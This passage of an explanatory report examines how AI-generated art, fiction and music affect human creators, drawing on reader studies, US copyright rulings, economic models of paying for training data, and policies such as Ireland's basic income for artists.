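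The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which the AI had extra training on copyrighted books and readers preferred its work to the experts'. The weakness that trained readers noticed was therefore at least partly a result of how people were using the models, not a fixed limit. But excerpts favour AI, because a reader of a few paragraphs can't tell whether a plot holds together or whether the writer has anything to say over 300 pages. The AI was also imitating existing authors' styles, which is very different from inventing a new one.

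Deezer's blind test doesn't answer the same question for music, because listeners who can't tell which song is AI-made may still like one much more than another.

### What a label changes

Other experiments keep the text the same and change what people believe about its author. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) paired the French writer Raymond Queneau's exercises in style with versions by GPT-4. One group of readers saw each pair without labels, a second saw the correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. If people choose GPT-4's text more often under his name than under its own, the text itself can't explain the difference.

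The "halo" in the title is the advantage a text gets from a human name. The study tested AI judges as well as people. If AI judges share the bias, they presumably learned it from human writing about machines and art, or from human ratings during training.

A more recent experiment found that an AI label did not reliably lower readers' ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 people rated short stories that were labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or unlabeled.

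| Label on the story | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 4.72 |
| AI | 4.52 |
| None | 4.37 |

Stories with the AI label were rated 0.2 points, or about 4%, lower than stories with the human label. Stories with no label got the lowest ratings, although the researchers had expected them to come in the middle. All of these differences could be due to chance. With so few readers in each group, the true effect of the AI label could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 0.2.

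The later study found less prejudice, but it used different texts and asked different questions, so the prejudice may not be fading. Choosing between two labelled texts draws attention to who wrote them, while rating a single story may not. Bookshops and streaming services that offer labelled AI work alongside human work may be closer to the choice between two texts.

### How much income could a preference for human work support?

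Whether the preference lasts depends on the reason for it. Some people avoid AI work because they expect it to be bad, and they will presumably stop as it improves. The blind tests suggest many general readers already have little reason to avoid it on those grounds. Others object to how AI firms obtained their training data, and licensing deals might satisfy them. People who want contact with another person have a more durable reason, since better software can't supply that. Human chess has kept its audience in much the same way.

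But people can prefer human work without being willing to pay much more for it. Suppose a reader would pay up to $10 for a novel by a person and values an AI novel 4% less. She will buy the AI novel if it is more than 40 cents cheaper. Ratings don't translate directly into prices, and some readers would refuse the AI novel at any price, but a small average preference gives human authors little protection against competitors whose costs are close to zero.

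A committed minority of buyers can support some creators. An illustrator who sells a $50 print to 1,000 people a year takes in $50,000. If 700 of them switch to free AI pictures, the other 300 would each have to spend about $167 a year to keep her revenue the same. A few artists with devoted followers could manage this. It would be much harder for someone who draws textbook diagrams, because the people who use the diagrams have never heard of her.

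Some businesses evidently take human authorship seriously, such as the Japanese clients who ask for proof of it and Hachette, which cancelled a largely AI-generated novel. But these examples don't show how large the market for human-made work is, and Hachette may have been protecting its reputation for honesty as much as responding to readers' tastes.

The preference is therefore likely to help performers and established authors more than newcomers, who have no following yet.

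### Does it matter who makes culture?

Suppose a woman has loved a novel for years and then learns that software wrote it. Some people would say she has lost nothing, since the words haven't changed. Others would say she was wrong to believe that somebody was telling her something.

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson (2026) describes mathematics as "a conversation stretching over millennia". On this view, a theorem or a song matters partly because one person made it and another took it up. If machines produced all the new work, there might be more of it, but people would no longer take part in the conversation. Mathematicians have begun to organise around this concern, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that they have formed several "alliances for human mathematics".

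When people admire a work whose maker they know nothing about, such as a cave painting, they still know that a person made it. A handprint on a cave wall moves people because somebody put a hand there 30,000 years ago, and an identical mark left by dripping water would not have the same effect.

The case for caring only about the works is also strong. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) retells the story that Euclid threw out a student who asked what he would gain from geometry. The story's point is that knowledge is worth having for itself, in which case it is worth having whether a person or an AI finds it. A child whose language has few books would gain a great deal from good stories in that language, and it would be hard to tell her that stories written by AI don't count. Established creators can also insist on human authorship to protect their position,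 as when earlier critics dismissed photography and drum machines.

Experiments that label the same text as human-written or AI-written can't settle this, because people on both sides can accept the results. Someone who thinks only the works matter would say that readers who rate the text lower because of its label are making a mistake. Someone who thinks of culture as a conversation would say the label gives readers relevant information, just as learning that a love letter was copied from a website would.

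The disagreement also affects what counts as stagnation. If only the works matter, a culture full of excellent new AI work would not be stagnant, even if hardly anyone wrote or painted. Those who see culture as a conversation would say it had still lost something important, which better AI art could not restore. Paying people to create might restore it, even if audiences preferred AI work.

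## Which policies could keep people creating?

Regular public payments to artists are supported by the best direct evidence, a randomised trial in Ireland. Copyright gets far more attention, but making AI firms pay for training data would not stop their products from competing with human work. In one economic model, payments for training data raise creators' incomes but also cause them to lose most of their customers.

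### What US copyright law requires

In US law, fair use sometimes lets people copy a copyrighted work without permission or payment. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it uses the work for a new purpose.

Creators can demand payment from AI firms for training on their work unless that training is fair use. Payment would address the second step of the stagnation argument by raising the reward for creating. It would do little about the first step, because a model trained on licensed novels competes with novelists just as well as one trained on unlicensed ones.

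In June 2025, two judges in the same California court treated similar facts differently. One of them, Judge Alsup, found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, after authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

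This was compensation for piracy, so it offers little reward for writing the next book. Under Alsup's ruling, an AI firm can buy one copy of a new novel and train on it, and the author receives only the royalty on that sale.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta, although it too had used pirated books, because the authors had no evidence of dilution. Authors in later cases can point to the falling revenue per book in self-published fiction, though this doesn't prove AI caused it. Both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

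The dilution theory is contested because the competing works don't have to copy anything. A thriller writer can't sue a rival for writing another thriller. Chhabria considers AI different because an AI firm copies the writer's books to build a system that can produce thrillers without limit.

The US Justice Department called the theory "deeply flawed" in September 2026. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports the department's view that courts should judge training separately from what a model later produces, and that a new work that merely shares a genre with an old one does no harm that copyright law recognises. The law professor Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks the department is mostly right. But these objections are about what counts as harm in law. Novelists could still lose income and write less,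 and Congress could still decide to respond.

Rights holders won an important appeal later that month. ROSS, a legal research start-up, had used summaries of court rulings from the database Westlaw to train a search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court held that this was not fair use. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had already switched. Losing customers this way is a much more direct harm than dilution.

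ROSS's software only retrieved passages from existing rulings. The court emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in cases that do, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the authors' group Authors Alliance, criticises the decision as harmful to fair use.

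The biggest undecided case combines lawsuits by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to settle the fair use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, argues that AI firms already buy licences for training data, so taking the same material for free costs creators sales.

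The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has proposed a middle position. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, it thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably isn't. Adopting this position would help publishers who are losing visitors to AI answers, but it would do little for illustrators. Meanwhile, eight new AI copyright lawsuits were filed in November alone, according to Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

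### Opt-outs and licences in other countries

| Place | Rule on commercial AI training | What creators can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts decide case by case | Sue or negotiate |
| European Union | Legal unless the rights holder has opted out | Opt out in a form that software can read |
| United Kingdom | Copying in the UK generally needs permission | Refuse or sell a licence |
| Japan | Generally legal unless it unreasonably harms the rights holder | Object in exceptional cases |

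Firms can easily avoid national rules if they can train their models abroad. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) points to Recital 106, which says that firms selling models in the EU should respect the EU's copyright opt-out wherever they trained the models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

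The British government proposed moving to an opt-out system like the EU's. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that only 3% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who answered the government's online consultation supported this plan, while 88% wanted to require AI firms to get a licence in every case. These figures don't measure public opinion, because people with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation. Harfield notes that an AI copyright proposal in Australia also met opposition.

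Letting an illustrator opt out of AI training does little for her income. If she is one of a million illustrators in the training data, removing her pictures leaves the model almost as good, and it can still compete with her. But an opt-out could encourage people to share their work. Artists on DeviantArt and photographers on Unsplash posted less after the sites made their work available for training, and some of them might have kept posting as much if they could have opted out.

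### How paying creators can cost them their customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a website that sells creators' pictures alongside AI pictures, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The website sets the prices and trains its AI on the creators' work. Creators who leave take their pictures out of the training data.

Suppose the website has 1,000 buyers, whose tastes are spread evenly between the styles of two illustrators. A picture in exactly the right style is worth $8 to a buyer if the better illustrator made it and $6 if the weaker one did. It is worth less if the style isn't quite right. The AI can match any taste, and its pictures are worth $7. The illustrators receive half of the revenue from their own pictures, and the weaker one needs $400 to cover her costs.

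The table compares a website that pays nothing for training data with one that must give the illustrators half of its AI revenue, split equally among them.

| | No payment for training data | Payment for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 200 | 0 |
| Better illustrator's sales | 400 | 50 |
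| AI sales | 400 | 950 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $400 | $1,663 |
| Better illustrator's income | $800 | $1,850 |
| Website's income | $4,000 | $3,513 |

If the website doesn't share its AI revenue with illustrators, it can't charge more than $4 for one of their pictures. At a higher price, the weaker illustrator would sell too little to cover her costs and would leave, taking her pictures with her. With a share of the AI revenue, she will stay even if nobody buys from her. The website can then raise the price of the illustrators' pictures and move buyers to AI, on which it earns more.

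Both illustrators are better off financially, but their combined number of customers falls from 600 to 50. Buyers lose too, because the total difference between what the pictures are worth to them and what they pay falls from $1,000 to about $12. The website also earns less in this case, so it would pay the illustrators only if the law required it.

If AI pictures became $1 more valuable, even the better illustrator would sell nothing. But if getting a good picture out of the AI took enough effort that each buyer would pay more than about $2.40 to avoid it, the weaker illustrator would start selling again.

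The model fits a stock-image website much better than a chatbot company, which doesn't sell novels and has no reason to protect novelists' sales. A writer also can't remove her books from an AI model that has already learned from them. Payments from chatbot companies might add to creators' income without reducing any sales that the companies would otherwise have protected.

For cultural stagnation, the model's bigger limitation is that it treats the quality of each creator's work as fixed. In the model, payments can keep people supplying training data, but that isn't evidence that they would produce anything better or newer. An equal split gives them little reason to, since in one version the weaker illustrator gets the same share even if her pictures barely improve the AI. Losing customers could also discourage people, because many artists want an audience as well as an income.

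### A bargaining agent that rewards originality

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate with an AI firm on behalf of many creators, much as collecting societies do for songwriters. A dominant firm needs illustrators as a group but hardly needs any one of them, so it can offer a single illustrator a low price. The intermediary would then divide the money according to how much each person's work adds. They intend this to remove the originality penalty, under which the most original creators are underpaid by the largest margin.

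Suppose two essayists write much the same thing about a popular subject, so their work is worth $60 to an AI firm whether it has one or both. A third essayist writes about something nobody else covers, and her work is also worth $60. If the firm pays $120 for everything, an equal split gives each essayist $40. A split based on what each adds gives the third essayist $60 and the other two $30 each.

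In the full proposal, each payment has a fixed part and a part that rises with effort. Dai and colleagues show that these payments would lead creators to do the ideal amount of work, but only if the intermediary knows how hard everyone works and how much their work is worth. They present the proposal as a first step.

Not knowing how much each contributor's work adds to an AI is a serious obstacle to paying them for it. One way to find out is to train the AI on different combinations of their work and compare the results, but even 20 contributors make more than a million combinations. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) concludes that this approach is practical only for sharing money among a few large data providers. Faster methods exist, but researchers disagree about whether they work on large models.

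Paying creators by volume is much easier, and Shutterstock's contributor fund does roughly that. But paying this way rewards people for uploading as many pictures as they can, including AI-made ones if the website can't detect them. American creators who set prices together could also break competition law, so an intermediary might need an exemption.

### Rules on websites and streaming services

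Platforms can act faster than courts, and their rules affect how much AI work competes for attention and income. The music website Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026, and the games store Steam asks developers to disclose their use of AI, as Woodbridge and O'Hare report. Pixiv has a separate ranking for AI images and lets users hide them.

Separate pages and labels for AI work keep it available to those who want it. They help human creators only if people are honest about using AI or detection is reliable. None of the self-published novels in the Amazon sales study carried such a label. Some AI firms attach a digital record of origin to their images, but a screenshot can remove it. The experiment with labelled short stories suggests that even honest labels may have little effect on people's choices.

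Platforms can enforce upload limits without identifying AI work. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. This stops the most extreme spam but still allows more than 1,000 books a year, far more than the 200-plus AI-assisted romance novels one writer reportedly released in a year. A limit of one a month would have prevented that while affecting few people who write their own novels, though it could inconvenience a publisher reissuing old books.

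Revenue thresholds make it less profitable to upload thousands of tracks that hardly anyone plays. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past year. An unknown songwriter loses only a few dollars per song, but the money goes to musicians who are already more popular. Fraudsters can also get around the threshold by playing fewer tracks more often.

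Chaimanowong suggests paying extra for scarce kinds of work. In the model, a work earns more when many viewers want that kind of work and few new works provide it. Suppose 20% of viewers want ink drawings and another 20% want anime portraits, but ink drawings make up only 5% of new works and anime portraits make up 45%. With one plausible setting of the model, an ink drawing earns √(20/5) = 2 and an anime portrait earns √(20/45), or about 0.67.

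An artist who draws in ink by hand earns 2, or 0.6 after subtracting 1.4 for her effort. If an AI picture earns 0.8 on average and takes no effort, she will use AI instead. A bonus of 0.3 for ink drawings would raise her net gain from drawing by hand to 0.9, so she would do that instead. AI users would rarely collect the bonus because, in the model, they can't control what the AI produces.

That assumption is the weak point, because people can ask a real image generator for an ink drawing. A bonus would attract AI users as soon as they heard about it. The scheme could still increase variety, but it wouldn't reliably pay for human work.

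### What unions have won

Union contracts can limit how employers use AI to reduce pay. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 set a precedent. Studios could not require writers to use AI, had to tell them if material they were given was AI-generated, and could not use AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed.

These terms protect the pay for each script, but they don't guarantee how many scripts studios will order. Film and television work has fallen since then largely because studios have made fewer productions.

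Video game performers struck for almost a year before agreeing on a contract in 2025. Game companies that signed it need a performer's consent to make a digital copy of their voice or movements, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. The contract doesn't cover the artists and programmers whose junior tasks are disappearing, and many companies haven't signed such agreements. When Particle6 presented an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood in 2025, the US actors' union objected that she was "not an actor", but it could not stop the company from promoting the character.

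Freelance illustrators and copywriters are among the people who have lost the most work, but they usually have no union contract, so bargaining by employees leaves out many who need help.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Public money can help people keep creating when their work pays less. In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists and other arts workers €325 a week. It chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and also followed a group who had missed out. Comparing the two groups gives much more reliable evidence than most research on creators' incomes.

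Recipients spent more time on creative work and were more likely to complete new pieces. A cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics found that they earned over €500 more a month from the arts and about €280 less from other jobs. Many had evidently used the money to replace income from the routine work that normally pays for creative time, the same work that AI threatens. The Irish government has since decided to continue the scheme.

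The analysis estimated a benefit of €1.39 for every €1 of public money. Much of this was a monetary value assigned to recipients' improved wellbeing, so the figure doesn't mean taxpayers got their money back. The trial did not test whether the new work was original, or whether people without a record in the arts would take up the arts if they could expect such a payment.

The main difficulty is the cost of reaching more people. Paying 2,000 people costs about €34 million a year before any savings on other benefits, and paying 8,000 would cost about €135 million.

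Li's model, in which too few people create, gives a reason for some subsidy to creators. In the version where 49% of people create and 73% would be best, paying each creator about 1.6 would close the gap. By comparison, creating is worth 6 to them after costs. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a subsidy can make people better off on average even after they pay for it in taxes.

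### Subsidies for trainees

Grants for artists don't help a junior programmer who can't get a first job. A government could pay firms to train beginners, which would address the concern about lost skills.

The subsidy might have to be large. In the earlier example, a junior cost the firm $70,000 a year more than AI, so if a grant covered only the $20,000 of seniors' time, the junior would still cost $50,000 more.

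Some of the money would also go towards trainees whom firms would have hired anyway. Suppose firms would take on 60 trainees without a grant and 80 with a grant of $20,000 per trainee. The government would then pay $1.6 million for 20 extra trainees, or $80,000 for each extra trainee.

A levy can make employers less likely to leave training to their rivals. Large British employers have paid an apprenticeship levy since 2017, whether or not they train anyone, and can get the money back to spend on training. Yet the number of young people starting apprenticeships in England fell over the next few years, and many employers used the money to train existing staff. Employers also can't use it for apprentices' wages, which are usually the biggest cost. A similar scheme for jobs affected by AI would need to be reserved for beginners and help with their pay.

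### The case against intervention

Many creators use AI, so they would bear some of the cost of restricting it. A survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries by Adobe, which sells AI tools, found that 86% used generative AI, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. If licence fees raised the price of a tool by $10 a month, a professional would hardly notice, but a freelancer earning $200 a month on Upwork, about the average in the study of ChatGPT's first months, would spend 5% of those earnings on the increase. Copyright has always involved this trade-off, because stronger rights reward existing work but make it more expensive to build on.

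The gains may also go mainly to large rights holders. If AI firms paid $10 million for 100 million pictures and a fund divided the money equally per picture, an illustrator with 200 pictures would get $20, while an agency with five million would get $500,000. The *Bartz* settlement was more equal because it set the same amount for every book, but it covered only books that Anthropic had pirated.

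Licensing could also strengthen the largest AI firms. The Justice Department argues that only they could afford the fees, which would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". This is a good argument against requiring every developer to negotiate thousands of separate licences, but a weaker one against a revenue-based fee, because a start-up with few customers would pay little. Chaimanowong notes that European policymakers have considered a related option, in which the law would permit training in exchange for a standard payment.

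Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department also warned that paid licensing would put American AI firms at a competitive disadvantage. If that slowed development, people would wait longer for useful tools, including tutors that could teach the next generation of artists and programmers. The size of the delay is uncertain. Anthropic continued to develop Claude after agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, so the largest firms can evidently bear large costs, but a small company building a tutor for a language with few speakers might not be able to.

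Grants to artists avoid most of these problems because they don't make AI tools more expensive or harder to build. But they have to be funded by taxes, so people who are happy with AI-made novels and music would pay for human work they may never read or hear.
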